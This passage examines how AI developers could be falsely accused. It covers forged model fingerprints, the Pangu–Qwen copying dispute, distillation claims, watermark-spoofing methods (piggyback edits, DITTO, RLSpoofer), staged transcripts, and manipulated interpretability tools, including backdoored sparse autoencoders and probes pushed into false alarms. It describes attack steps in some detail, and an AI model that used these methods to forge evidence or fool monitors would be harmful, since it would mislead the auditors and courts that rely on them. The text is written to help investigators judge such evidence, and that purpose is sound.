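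The last two rows matter most for a false charge of copying, because they show one company's model imitating another's. Almost every imitation passed the style test, but LLMmap rejected nearly all of them, so a judge should ask for tests that rely on different features. A general knowledge test can also help, since the disguised Gemma model still scored 38 per cent on one where the real 7B model scored 59 per cent.

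GhostPrint harms customers, but someone could adapt it to frame a developer. A forger could take Northgate's open-weight model, train it to imitate a competitor's fingerprint and offer it through a resale service under Northgate's name. Anyone who tested that service would find false evidence that Northgate had copied the competitor. Customers of a resale service can't see the weights, so they can't check them against the hash of Northgate's release. An accusation should therefore rest on tests of the developer's own service or of a file whose hash matches the official release.

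Ordinary settings can cause such tests to give wrong results even when nobody has forged anything. One such setting is *temperature*, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. *DISTDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared fingerprints of 41 models and found that, on average, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 changed a model's fingerprint more than switching to another model of the same family did. The paper's own method collects reference answers at several settings and picked the right model out of 115 in 81 to 90 per cent of cases. However, the right model was always among the candidates, and a method that picks the nearest candidate will pick a wrong one when the true model is missing.

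### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Pangu Pro MoE, a language model that Huawei released in mid-2025 and said it had trained from scratch. Within days, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) claimed that Huawei had built it from Qwen-2.5 14B, an open-weight model from its competitor Alibaba. The accusers called themselves the Honest AGI community and gave a webmail address but no institution, and their real identities remain unclear.

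They alleged *upcycling*, which means converting an ordinary model into a larger one with several interchangeable parts, called experts, and training it further. Their evidence is a simple statistic. Each layer of a language model contains four blocks of weights, called Q, K, V and O, that control how it relates words to one another. For each layer, they calculated the standard deviation of the weights in a block, which gives a sequence with one number per layer:

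S = (σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_L)

They then found that the two models' sequences had correlations of 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models they compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Known descendants, including a Qwen model that Alibaba had upcycled, had curves very similar to their originals'. The weights in another part of Pangu's layers also resembled Qwen's.

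This is a reason to investigate, but the statistic has weaknesses. Correlation compares the shape of two curves and ignores the weights themselves. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, 21, 29, 40 have a correlation of 0.998 although they share no numbers. If two developers use similar designs and training recipes, the spread of their weights may vary similarly across layers. Neighbouring layers also tend to resemble each other, so the sequence contains less independent evidence than its length suggests. Yoon and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, not far below Pangu's. Twelve models are too few to show how often unrelated ones reach 0.927. Critics on GitHub, where the accusation appeared, said the same calculation gave values above 0.8 for Baichuan2-13B, a model from a third company.

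The paper has other flaws. It gives Pangu's training text as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another, and it lists the wrong authors for at least one of its references. It also notes that Pangu divides text into tokens differently from Qwen, which counts somewhat against copying, and explains the difference with a guess. Finally, it infers intent from similar weights, stating that core contributors were "probably aware of their misconduct", which no statistic about weights can show.

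Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied in July 2025 that it had built Pangu by further training another company's model. It said that some of Pangu's code drew on open-source projects and that it had followed their licences. A lab can reuse code and still train its own weights. Soon afterwards, someone who claimed to work on Pangu posted a text alleging that colleagues had passed off other companies' models as their own. Nobody appears to have verified the allegations or the author's identity. The author could have been a disgruntled employee or anyone who had followed the dispute.

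A year later, *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) independently tested the statistic, along with other methods, on more than 110 pairs of models. The statistic gave high scores to models that shared a base, but it often failed to distinguish unrelated models from models of different sizes in the same series, whose developer had used the same design and training process. Two models can therefore score fairly high without a common origin. The paper rescaled its scores to run from 0 to 1, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.927, and its result doesn't settle the accusation against Huawei.

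Newer methods compare the structure of the weights in more detail and better separate related models from unrelated ones. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reports scores of at least 0.97 for related models and at most 0.23 for unrelated ones, in a set of 29 pairs that included compressed copies. With a gap that wide, a high score for Pangu and Qwen would be much harder to explain away, provided the testers fixed the method and threshold before looking at the two models. Huawei could also settle the matter with saved versions of Pangu from early in its training, since a model trained from scratch starts with random weights, while one upcycled from Qwen starts with Qwen's.

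### Accusations of distillation

A company can also copy a model's abilities without its weights, by collecting the model's answers and training its own model on them. This is called *distillation*. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models, and repeated the accusation to a US congressional committee in February 2026. That same month, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

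The main evidence for such accusations is the accuser's own records. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from partners. It published totals and descriptions, but outsiders could not check the logs. The records may well be accurate, and faking months of traffic that also fits other companies' records would be hard. But as with other network evidence, a third party can rent addresses or open accounts that point to someone else. The records also show only that somebody collected the answers, not that a particular model learned from them.

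Tests of the finished model may not supply that step. *TokenPrint* (2026) compared the first tokens of various models' replies with those of DeepSeek-V3. Several of these models were known to be distilled. They were Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on answers from its R1 model, which was built on V3. Two of the distilled Qwen models matched V3 on 85 per cent of the questions, but two ordinary Qwen3 models matched it on 86 per cent, and InternLM, from another Chinese laboratory, on 85 per cent. As a group, the distilled models did not differ significantly from the other Chinese laboratories' models (p = 0.13, with 13 models).

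An accuser that treated 85 per cent agreement as proof of distillation would have accused InternLM too. Comparing a suspect model with the model it started from is more informative. The distilled Llama 8B agreed with V3 on 79 per cent of the questions, while the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B agreed with V3 on 69 per cent, which suggests that distillation left some trace. An outside accuser can make that comparison only if it knows which model the suspect started from.

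### Models that give another model's name

People often support accusations of distillation with screenshots in which a model says it is a competitor's model. In December 2024, users found that DeepSeek-V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT. A year earlier, Google's Gemini had told users who asked in Chinese that it was Baidu's Ernie model.

A model has no way to look up where it came from. When asked what it is, it produces a name that is likely given its training text and instructions. The web contains many conversations in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT, so a model can learn the phrase even if its developer never sent a question to OpenAI. Distillation, or training on ChatGPT's outputs, could produce the same reply, so the reply is weak evidence for either explanation.

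A model's statement of its own name is also easy to fake. A user can tell a model to call itself Claude, either earlier in the conversation or in hidden instructions, and then crop the screenshot. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model to give a false name. LLMmap's questions include "Which model is this?", and GhostPrint trained weak models to pass that test. A forger without access to the weights could publish many invented conversations in which Heron introduces itself as a competitor's model, and wait for Northgate to collect them as training data.

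A developer can also train its model to give the right name, so a correct answer does not prove that the model wasn't copied. An investigator who wants to use these answers as evidence at all should ask the model its name hundreds of times through the developer's own service, in several languages and without other instructions. The investigator should also ask models from developers not suspected of copying the same question.

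## Forged output watermarks and fake transcripts

Someone can also accuse a provider over a single piece of text that its model supposedly wrote, such as a threat or dangerous medical advice. The evidence may be a screenshot or a positive result from a watermark detector. An *output watermark* is a statistical pattern that some providers add to their models' text so that a detector can identify which model wrote it. Forgers can add the same pattern to text the model never produced.

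### The green-list watermark

In *MarkSec* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues describe the best-known scheme, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. Before the model picks each token, the scheme uses a secret key and the preceding token or tokens to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model picks them more often. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a text. The detector calculates

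z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number of green tokens, and γ is the fraction of the vocabulary that is green. A person who writes without the key should use about γT green tokens, and z is the number of standard deviations by which g exceeds γT.

Suppose Northgate watermarks the answers of its model Heron with γ = 0.25. A 200-token text from any other source would have about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the text under investigation has 90, its z-score is 40/6.1, or about 6.5. At this length, a detection threshold of z = 4 requires at least 75 green tokens, which an unrelated text would have less than once in 10,000 times.

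Long texts give much stronger evidence than short ones. With the same share of green tokens, a 50-token message would score only 3.3 and fall below the threshold.

### Editing a genuine answer

Suppose the 200 tokens are Heron's advice on taking a painkiller, which warns the reader twice never to exceed the stated dose. A forger changes "never" to "always" in both places. Each change can affect two tokens, the replaced word and the one after it, whose green list depended on that word. If the forger loses three green tokens this way, 87 remain and z is still about 6.0. The detector attributes the dangerous advice to Heron, and would do so even if the forger had lost another 12 green tokens.

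In *piggyback spoofing*, a forger edits watermarked text to change its meaning while leaving the watermark detectable. The forger needs no key, no access to the detector and hardly any skill. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model praises an award winner called K.G. The forger changes "problem-solver" to "troublemaker" and "outstanding" to "questionable" in the description of her character. The edit lowers the share of green words from 95 to 85 per cent, which is still strong evidence of a watermark.

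The detector correctly attributes most of the text to the model, but it cannot identify which words somebody changed, and the accusation may depend on only two of those words.

### Learning the watermark from samples

A piggyback forger has to start from something the model wrote. To watermark a text of his own, he must learn which words the watermark favours. An, Park and colleagues (2025), in *DITTO*, do this by exploiting a side effect of training: a model trained on watermarked text picks up some of the watermark. Their attack has three steps:

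1. Collect answers from the victim's model and fine-tune a small open-weight model on them.
2. Compare the small model's scores for each possible next token before and after fine-tuning. Average the differences over all the texts, and separately over the places where the same short sequence of tokens came before. Averaging cancels most of what the model learned about particular subjects and leaves the watermark's preferences.
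3. Add these preferences to the scores of an unwatermarked model as it writes.

The last step uses the formula

l′(c) = l(c) + α × EWS(c)

where c is the text so far, l(c) is the list of original scores, EWS(c) is the extracted watermark signal and α sets its strength.

In the main tests, the forger used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to imitate the victim, a Llama model with 8 billion, after collecting about 10,000 samples of the victim's output. At a threshold meant to allow 1 per cent false alarms, the detector flagged 70 per cent of the forged book reports as watermarked, compared with 75 per cent of the victim's genuine ones. It also flagged 9 per cent of the smaller model's ordinary reports, which had no watermark. The test set had only 100 texts, but a provider accused because of a detector's result should still ask for the detector's error rate on texts like the one in dispute.

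An and colleagues also attacked SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, which selects tokens through a series of contests that depend on a secret key. Forgeries from the same pair of models passed 84 per cent of the time for creative writing but only 13 per cent of the time for book reports, barely more often than ordinary text did. The paper's conclusion that DITTO can universally imitate such patterns is therefore too strong.

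A forger can manage with far fewer samples. Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *RLSpoofer*, used 100 pairs, each made up of an ordinary text and the victim model's watermarked paraphrase of it. They trained a small model to rewrite any given text so that it keeps its meaning and gains the watermark. During training, the small model earns a reward for each token:

r = (1 − p_max) × log(P_wm / P_h)

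P_wm is the probability that a reference model assigns to the token given the watermarked paraphrase, and P_h is the probability it assigns given the original. Their ratio is high for words that the watermark seems to favour. The factor p_max is the probability of the most likely next token given the original, and it shrinks the reward where only one word fits. The model therefore keeps most numbers unchanged and replaces adjectives, verbs and adverbs, which have more substitutes. It also earns a reward for preserving the meaning of the whole text.

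The forger had neither the key nor the detector. The victim was again the 8-billion-weight Llama model, and the attacking model was a 4-billion-weight Qwen model that took about an hour and a half to train on four graphics processors. Huang and colleagues tested it on 400 texts of 500 tokens and counted a forgery as successful if the detector accepted it and an automatic similarity score exceeded 0.7. Against one scheme, PF-Watermark, 62 per cent of forgeries succeeded. In a separate comparison of training-set sizes, the success rate against this scheme was 21 per cent with 50 pairs, 61 per cent with 100 and 25 per cent with 200, so 62 per cent may be close to a lucky best case.

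### Comparing attacks and schemes

Huang and colleagues also ran DITTO and plain fine-tuning on 10,000 samples under the same conditions. For the 4-billion-weight Qwen model, the table shows the percentage of forgeries that passed the detector and kept their meaning.

| Watermark | Fine-tuning only | DITTO | RLSpoofer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list that depends on preceding tokens (KGW) | 57.0 | 36.5 | 58.0 |
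| Green list with detection weighted by word choice (EWD) | 51.3 | 56.0 | 56.5 |
| Green list used only where several words fit (SWEET) | 37.3 | 43.3 | 52.3 |
| One fixed green list (Unigram) | 28.0 | 2.3 | 54.8 |
| Secret sampling rule (PF-Watermark) | 6.0 | 3.5 | 62.0 |
| Secret sampling rule based on meaning (PMark) | 21.5 | 16.5 | 36.3 |

DITTO does worse here than in its own paper partly because the forger must convey a given message. Against EWD, 94.3 per cent of DITTO's texts passed the detector, but many no longer kept the original meaning. That matters to someone who wants to frame a provider for a particular threat, but not to someone who only wants to flood the web with watermarked rubbish.

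*MarkSec* compares watermark-removal attacks across six schemes, but tests forgery only on the green-list scheme. The detector accepted 98 to 100 per cent of the forgeries made with an attack called DE-MARK, and 47 to 64 per cent also met a minimum quality standard set by an AI judge. It accepted at most 1 per cent of those made with JSV, an older attack. DE-MARK queries the live model and uses its token probabilities, while JSV works from collected texts. But JSV did better in An and colleagues' tests, where 10 to 42 per cent of its forgeries passed at the 1 per cent threshold, so one failed attack is poor evidence that a watermark is safe.

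### Why durable watermarks are easier to forge

Providers want a watermark to survive light rewriting, because otherwise anyone could remove it by changing a few words. A watermark that survives harmless edits also survives malicious ones, unless the detector can distinguish them.

The number of preceding tokens that determine each list creates a similar conflict. If the list depends on h tokens, replacing one word can disturb the watermark at h + 1 tokens, so a small h makes the watermark more durable but also easier to forge, because the forger has fewer contexts to learn. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 possible contexts when h is 1 and 2.5 billion when h is 2. *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* (Shen, Huang and Wan, 2025) proposes a scheme in which several tokens in the same window can each support detection, and reports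 gains against both removal and forgery. A longer window alone may not prevent forgery, since DE-MARK's forgeries also passed detection in *MarkSec*'s tests with h = 3.

Newer defences against piggyback spoofing often use two watermarks. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a durable watermark and a fragile one into every token. The durable watermark depends on the preceding token and the fragile one on all the preceding text, so changing a word spoils the fragile watermark from that point on. If a text passes the durable test but fails the fragile one, the detector reports it as altered. This method caught 89.5 to 100 per cent of altered texts at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, while single watermarks caught at most 23.1 per cent.

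Combining the two signals makes the watermark somewhat less durable. When both signals had equal weight, the detector recognised 79 to 82 per cent of paraphrased texts, compared with 90 to 98 per cent for a fixed green list. Giving the durable signal four times the weight raised this to between 83 and 92 per cent. The altered texts in these tests had more changes than the painkiller advice, where changing two words in about 200 tokens was enough. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a change near the end leaves most of the fragile watermark intact. The detector also can't distinguish a reversed warning from a corrected typing error.

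Other designs try to make the watermark depend on meaning. In the defence by Liu, Liu and colleagues, a separate model reads the whole text before choosing the green list. It learns to choose similar lists for paraphrases and different ones when someone reverses the sentiment or inserts hate speech, so that the watermark disappears after a malicious edit. In *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking*, An, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that this improved security but made genuine and paraphrased texts harder to detect. They trained the list-choosing model directly on all these goals and reported a better balance. They also had to stop the model from learning to treat all hateful text as unwatermarked, which would let a provider escape attribution for hate speech its model really wrote.

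*DualGuard* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses a different watermark when the model itself writes something harmful, so the detector can look for signs that harmful text came from the model and not from a later edit. In one test on news articles, it caught 82 per cent of malicious edits at a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, but only 35 per cent at a 5 per cent rate. Those error rates are too high for the detector's result to settle a serious accusation.

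### Attribution by ledger

A provider could avoid relying on a statistical pattern by keeping a record of what its model wrote. Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, build their definition of attribution on such a record. Their *ledger* is a log of every prompt x and response u, to which the provider can add entries but from which it can't remove any:

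Π = ((x₁, u₁), (x₂, u₂), …)

For each exchange, a rule R selects the passages of the response that count as the provider's. The set of all attributable texts is

R(Π) = R(x₁, u₁) ∪ R(x₂, u₂) ∪ …

In the strict version, only exact passages from recorded responses can belong to this set. The sentences telling patients to exceed the dose would not be attributable to Northgate, because Heron never wrote them, but the unaltered sentences around them could be. Song and Shahabi also define a looser version that allows a fixed number of word substitutions. This helps trace lightly edited text, but allowing two substitutions would again attribute the forged advice to Northgate.

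A text's presence in the log is not enough to make it attributable to the model. A user can write "copy:" followed by a page of *The Hobbit*, and the model will probably repeat the page, which adds it to the log. A forger could plant a threat the same way. Song and Shahabi therefore require that a text someone chose in advance has almost no chance of becoming attributable, whatever prompts that person uses. In practice, the attribution rule must reject passages the model was very likely to write given the prompt.

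This condition suits claims of ownership better than accusations of harm. If Heron recommended an overdose nearly every time a patient asked an ordinary question, the advice would be highly predictable, so the condition might exclude it even though Northgate should still be held responsible. A judge deciding who is to blame needs to see the prompt and the complete response, because an exact quotation can mislead if someone has cut off the preceding words "it is a myth that".

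Song and Shahabi treat the ledger as an ideal rather than a practical system. A leak would expose private conversations, storing them creates duties under European data protection law, and some business services promise to retain nothing. Song and Shahabi would prefer a watermark that gives the same answers as the ledger without storing conversations. The watermark they analyse for ordinary language models does not achieve this, because someone who can query the model may be able to produce text that the watermark test accepts but the ledger would reject.

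### Screenshots and chat logs

A screenshot is much weaker evidence than a ledger entry. Anyone can change the words on a web page in their own browser before taking the picture, and a chat log saved as a text file is even easier to edit.

A genuine reply can mislead as well. Software that uses a model usually sends it a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the chat window doesn't show. A forger can use the system prompt or an earlier message to tell Heron to play a murderous character, then publish only an innocent question and the alarming answer. With an open-weight model, the forger can also write the beginning of the reply and let the model continue it.

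A forger who can try often enough may not need any instructions. Suppose Heron gives a threatening reply to a harmless question once in 1,000 times. Someone who asks 3,000 times has a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of getting at least one. The published transcript would be authentic, but readers would assume the reply was typical. The auditor in the earlier Heron example avoided this problem by reporting all 200 requests.

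The reply may also come from another model. A forger can fine-tune a copy of Heron to make threats, run it on his own computer behind a page that looks like Northgate's, and record a video of the conversation. Repeating the prompt on Northgate's own service is a useful test, but it may not reproduce a genuine reply if the reply is rare or Northgate has since updated the model.

### Signed replies and their privacy cost

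A provider could settle many of these disputes by digitally signing every reply. Signing the model's weights would not settle them, because that signature doesn't cover individual replies. What a signed reply proves depends on what else the provider signs with it. In the table, "whole exchange" means the reply, the system prompt, the full conversation, the settings, the model version and the time.

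| What the forger did | Signature on the reply alone | Signature on the whole exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or edited the reply | The check fails | The check fails |
| Hid a system prompt or part of the conversation | The check passes, and the reader is misled | The missing text is needed for the check |
| Picked one bad reply out of thousands | The check passes, and the reader is misled | The same, unless the provider also kept a count of requests |
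| Used another model | No valid signature from the provider | No valid signature from the provider |

The provider should sign the text that the reader receives. Feng and colleagues tested Bileve, an earlier scheme that hides a signature of the token numbers in the text. When the detector split the text into tokens again, the numbers often differed, and the check failed on 91.1 per cent of unaltered texts. Standardising spaces and invisible characters before signing would prevent similar failures when someone copies a reply from a web page.

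The provider can give the signed record to the user and delete its own copy, so signing would be compatible with a promise to retain no data. However, anyone who steals the record can prove that the conversation was real, so the user can no longer plausibly deny it. A company that builds a product on Heron may also want to keep its system prompt secret. In that case, the provider could sign a cryptographic commitment to the prompt, and the company could reveal the prompt to a judge if there was a dispute.

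A log can also store cryptographic commitments to conversations instead of the conversations themselves, with each user keeping the data needed to open their own commitments. A thief who copied the log might still see who used the service and when, but not what anyone wrote. A user could later prove that a particular exchange was in the log, but nobody could search the log for similar wording.

A dishonest provider might leave an embarrassing exchange out of its log, or refuse to sign harmful replies. A provider's claim that it has no record of an exchange is a weak defence if it can edit the log. A signed copy held by the user is stronger evidence, because the provider can't delete it and, to disown it, would have to argue that someone had stolen its key.

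## Manipulating interpretability tools

An accuser can also present evidence from inside the model. *Interpretability tools* analyse a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and turn them into something a person can read. This evidence is persuasive because it seems to show why the model gave an answer, but a forger who controls any one of the model's weights, the input or the tool itself can change the result.

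A *heat map* marks the parts of an input that mattered most to the answer, such as the pixels that led a classifier to recognise a dog. A *feature image* shows what one unit inside an image classifier responds to. It can be a set of photographs that activate the unit strongly, or a synthetic picture that a program makes by adjusting random noise to maximise the unit's activation. A *sparse autoencoder* splits a language model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label each feature based on the texts that activate it. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) recounts that researchers found features related to deception and sycophancy in Claude 3 Sonnet. A chart showing a "deception" feature active during a customer's conversation would look damaging even if every answer was honest.

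Most researchers who have attacked interpretability tools studied whether a developer could hide a model's faults, or how stable the tools are. Hardly any tested whether someone could frame an innocent developer, so the evidence on framing is largely indirect.

### Heat maps from altered weights

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned image classifiers to change their heat maps but not their answers. They minimised

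L = L_C + λ L_F

L_C is the ordinary classification error, which keeps the model accurate. L_F measures how far the heat map is from the one the attacker wants, and λ sets how much that counts. To make the map highlight a chosen region in every picture, they used

L_F = average of ‖h(w) − m‖² / d

Here h(w) is the heat map that the model produces with weights w, d is the number of values in it, and m is a mask with 1 where the attacker wants high importance and 0 elsewhere.

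In a more ambitious test, they tried to swap the maps for two objects. In pictures containing both an African elephant and a fire engine, the map for "elephant" was supposed to highlight the fire engine, and vice versa. A swap counted as successful if an object's new map was much more similar to the other object's original map than to its own original map. The table gives the results on 200 pictures for two ways of computing heat maps, LRP and Grad-CAM, each with a model altered to fool that method. The accuracy figures are for ImageNet.

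| Model | LRP maps swapped (elephant; fire engine) | Grad-CAM maps swapped (elephant; fire engine) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after (LRP; Grad-CAM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 94.5%; 95.0% | 1.0%; 70.0% | 72.4% | 71.3%; 71.2% |
| ResNet50 | 34.0%; 31.5% | 76.0%; 87.5% | 76.1% | 74.7%; 75.9% |
| DenseNet121 | 0.0%; 0.0% | 4.0%; 0.0% | 74.4% | 71.9%; 71.7% |

The swap worked much better on some models than others, and it almost always failed on DenseNet121. Simpler manipulations, such as hiding the most important pixels, worked on all three models.

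Heo and colleagues also tested whether their altered models had started to use different parts of the image. They disturbed pixels in the order of importance given by a heat map and measured how quickly the prediction got worse. In a DenseNet121 altered to hide its most important pixels, disturbing the pixels highlighted by the original map still worsened the prediction most. Disturbing those highlighted by the false map worsened it less than disturbing random pixels. An auditor can run the same test on a suspicious heat map without the original model.

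A forger can also limit the false map to inputs that contain a trigger. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, in *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors* (2023), fine-tuned a small classifier on CIFAR-10 with

L = (1 − λ) × classification error + λ × distance(h(x), r)

where r is the original model's map for an ordinary picture x and the attacker's chosen map for a picture with the trigger. The trigger was a patch covering 1.6 per cent of the picture. In their *red-herring attack*, it also changed the answer. Practically every picture with the patch became an "automobile", and the heat map showed a shape the attackers had chosen. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at 91.7 per cent or higher, compared with 91.9 per cent before. They also attacked an Android malware detector, which then approved malicious programs while the explanation highlighted harmless features.

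In a variant, the trigger was meant to change the heat map without changing the answer. This would be more useful to an accuser, because the heat map alone would serve as false evidence against a model that had done nothing wrong. However, the trigger reduced accuracy by 3 to 10 percentage points in most tests.

### False feature images

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, made a unit that responds to feathers display a doughnut. They used the classifier's existing feather unit F and doughnut unit D, and added a detector E that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a synthetic picture. Three further units then compute

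B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

With a very large constant k, B is zero for photographs and C is zero for synthetic pictures. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but a program that searches for the synthetic picture that activates A most strongly finds a doughnut. When Geirhos and colleagues altered every unit in the last layer of the Inception-V1 classifier, its accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. They could also insert a picture of their choice, such as the Mona Lisa.

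An auditor could notice the extra units the circuit needs by comparing the model's design with the published one. Showing unit A ordinary photographs of doughnuts would also expose the forgery, because the unit does not respond to them. Geirhos and colleagues add that even in untouched classifiers, synthetic feature images mostly activate different units from natural photographs, so the synthetic images are weak evidence about ordinary behaviour.

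A similar attack works on feature images made of photographs. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the classifier AlexNet until goldfish appeared among the photographs that most strongly activated many units in one layer. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. The synthetic images hardly changed. One unit's synthetic image still suggested cats, although most of its top photographs showed goldfish. An auditor who used both methods would have seen the contradiction.

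A year later, *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) described an attack that changed both kinds of image at once, which made that contradiction an unreliable warning. The attack did not fool another method, which traces the *circuit* of connected units behind a feature, but the paper also described a new attack that did.

### Choosing the inputs for an untouched model

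A forger who cannot alter the weights can still search for inputs that make an interpretability tool produce the result they want. Checking the hash does not detect this because the weights are unchanged, as with natural backdoors.

A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder:

z = φ(Wh + a)

ĥ = Dz + b

The encoder turns the activations h into feature strengths z, and φ sets most of them to zero. The decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ of the original activations. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how far someone could change z by changing one token of a prompt. They adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the search that also finds triggers in models nobody tampered with. They measured overlap as the share of the most active features that two texts have in common, and tried four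 scenarios:

| Aim | Features attacked | Result of changing one token |
|---|---|---|
| Move away from the original reading | The whole set | Overlap with the original fell to roughly 20 to 30 per cent |
| Imitate the reading of an unrelated text | The whole set | Overlap with that text nearly doubled |
| Switch the strongest feature off or the weakest on | One feature | Switching off usually worked, but switching on consistently failed |
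| Switch a feature to match an unrelated text | One feature | Usually worked |

In the single-feature tests that worked, the search changed more than 60 per cent of the chosen features, and about 90 per cent when the aim was to switch them off. These figures are for Gemma2-9B, and the trends were similar for a smaller Gemma model and Llama3-8B. Li and colleagues suspect that the search failed on the weakest features because many of them never activate on any text.

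The models' activations changed much less than the autoencoder's readings. Li and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read the activations directly, to recognise concepts such as whether a prompt was harmful. After the one-token changes, the rate at which the probes missed the right concept rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and in several tests it didn't rise. The models' summaries of the texts also changed little. These checks show that the models still processed the text in a similar way, but they didn't test how a model would answer a request.

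Probes can also be made to raise false alarms. In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, Blandfort and Graham (2025) attacked a probe meant to recognise high-stakes conversations. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 write harmless conversations, told it after each round which ones had set off the probe, and asked for more. For a probe on Llama-3.3-70B, 20 per cent of the first batch caused false alarms, rising to 88 per cent in the second half of the rounds. Three open-weight models given the same task had overall success rates of only 6 to 18 per cent. One conversation that set off a probe on a smaller model was about whether to buy a 99-cent set of drawing brushes whose licence mentions damages and arbitration.

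This is direct evidence that someone can produce an alarming reading from an untouched model and a harmless text. But a "high-stakes" reading does not imply that the model did anything wrong, and when GPT-5 had to set its harmless conversations in a scenario about a misaligned AI, the probe misclassified only 3 per cent of them in a single run. GPT-5 also wrote both sides of each conversation, whereas a forger trying to incriminate Heron would have to write a user message that makes Heron's own reply trigger the probe. Blandfort and Graham expect this to be harder.

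### A backdoor in the autoencoder

A tool that somebody else has altered can also mislead an auditor. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) left three language models untouched and retrained only the decoder of a sparse autoencoder. Researchers sometimes replace a running model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions so that they can adjust individual features. When the altered decoder produced those reconstructions, the model added a line printing "Hello World" to its programs if the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not if it gave 2023.

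At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, this happened on 98.6 per cent of the test tasks for 2024 and on none for 2023. At another layer, only 7.9 per cent of tasks gave the right result for both years. Neither the model alone nor the model with the original autoencoder ever added the line.

The usual quality tests might not reveal the change. On Gemma, a standard score for how well the autoencoder preserves the model's performance moved by at most 0.35 percentage points at the three layers tested. But on Qwen3 1.7B, the score fell from 76.8 to 60.5 per cent at one layer. Ahlers and colleagues didn't change the encoder, so it still gives the same feature strengths for the same activations.

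They present this as a danger to people who use downloaded autoencoders, not as a way to frame a developer. But it is the closest experiment to framing, since it makes a model with no backdoor appear to have one that responds to a trigger. An auditor who ran Heron with such an autoencoder could report in good faith that Heron writes sabotaged code in certain years. Running the same prompts without the autoencoder would clear Northgate within minutes.

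### Making an innocent model look guilty

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that altered an innocent model so that a heat map or feature image incriminated it. The claim that this would work is inferred from the methods.

Heo and colleagues begin with a developer whose income-prediction model relies on race and sex. He hides this by fine-tuning the model with a mask that is zero for those two features. The same formula accepts any mask, so a forger could fine-tune a copy of a fair model with a mask that is 1 for those features. The term L_C would keep the predictions nearly unchanged, while the heat map would suggest that the model relies on race. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a theoretical result from 2020 that supports this. An explanation method that meets certain natural conditions cannot always distinguish a fair model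 from an unfair one. When it cannot, its output does not establish a developer's guilt or innocence.

Incriminating a model may still be harder than hiding its faults. Li and colleagues found it easier to suppress strong features than to create specific new ones, and in their main test they made harmful prompts look harmless. Someone who wants to frame a developer would need to make harmless prompts look harmful. The attacks on weights described above used image classifiers, so their success rates may not apply to language models.

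*RedHerring Attack* (2025) alters texts to cause false alarms, in which a detector reports an attack although the classifier it protects still gives the right answer. This is meant to make moderators distrust the detector, but a forger could use similar texts to suggest that someone was attacking a system.

Accusations about hidden motives are the most vulnerable to forged interpretability readings. Anyone can test an allegation that Heron leaves out password checks by asking it for programs and counting how many lack them. But if Heron is accused of "intending to deceive" while giving correct answers, there is no bad behaviour to count, so the reading is the only evidence.

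A change in active features is also weak evidence of a trigger. In the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues explored whether a trigger would significantly change the set of active features in a poisoned model but not in a clean one. Li and colleagues' results show that a well-chosen token can replace most of the active features in a model nobody poisoned. A forger could present that token as the trigger and the change as proof. To use this test, an auditor would therefore need to know how much the best token found by a search changes the active features in clean models.

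### Rerunning the analysis on verified files

Repeating the analysis on a file with the official hash exposes every forgery that depends on altered weights, however well it fools the tools, just as it does with false charges of copying. If the heat map highlights race only in the accuser's copy, somebody changed that copy.

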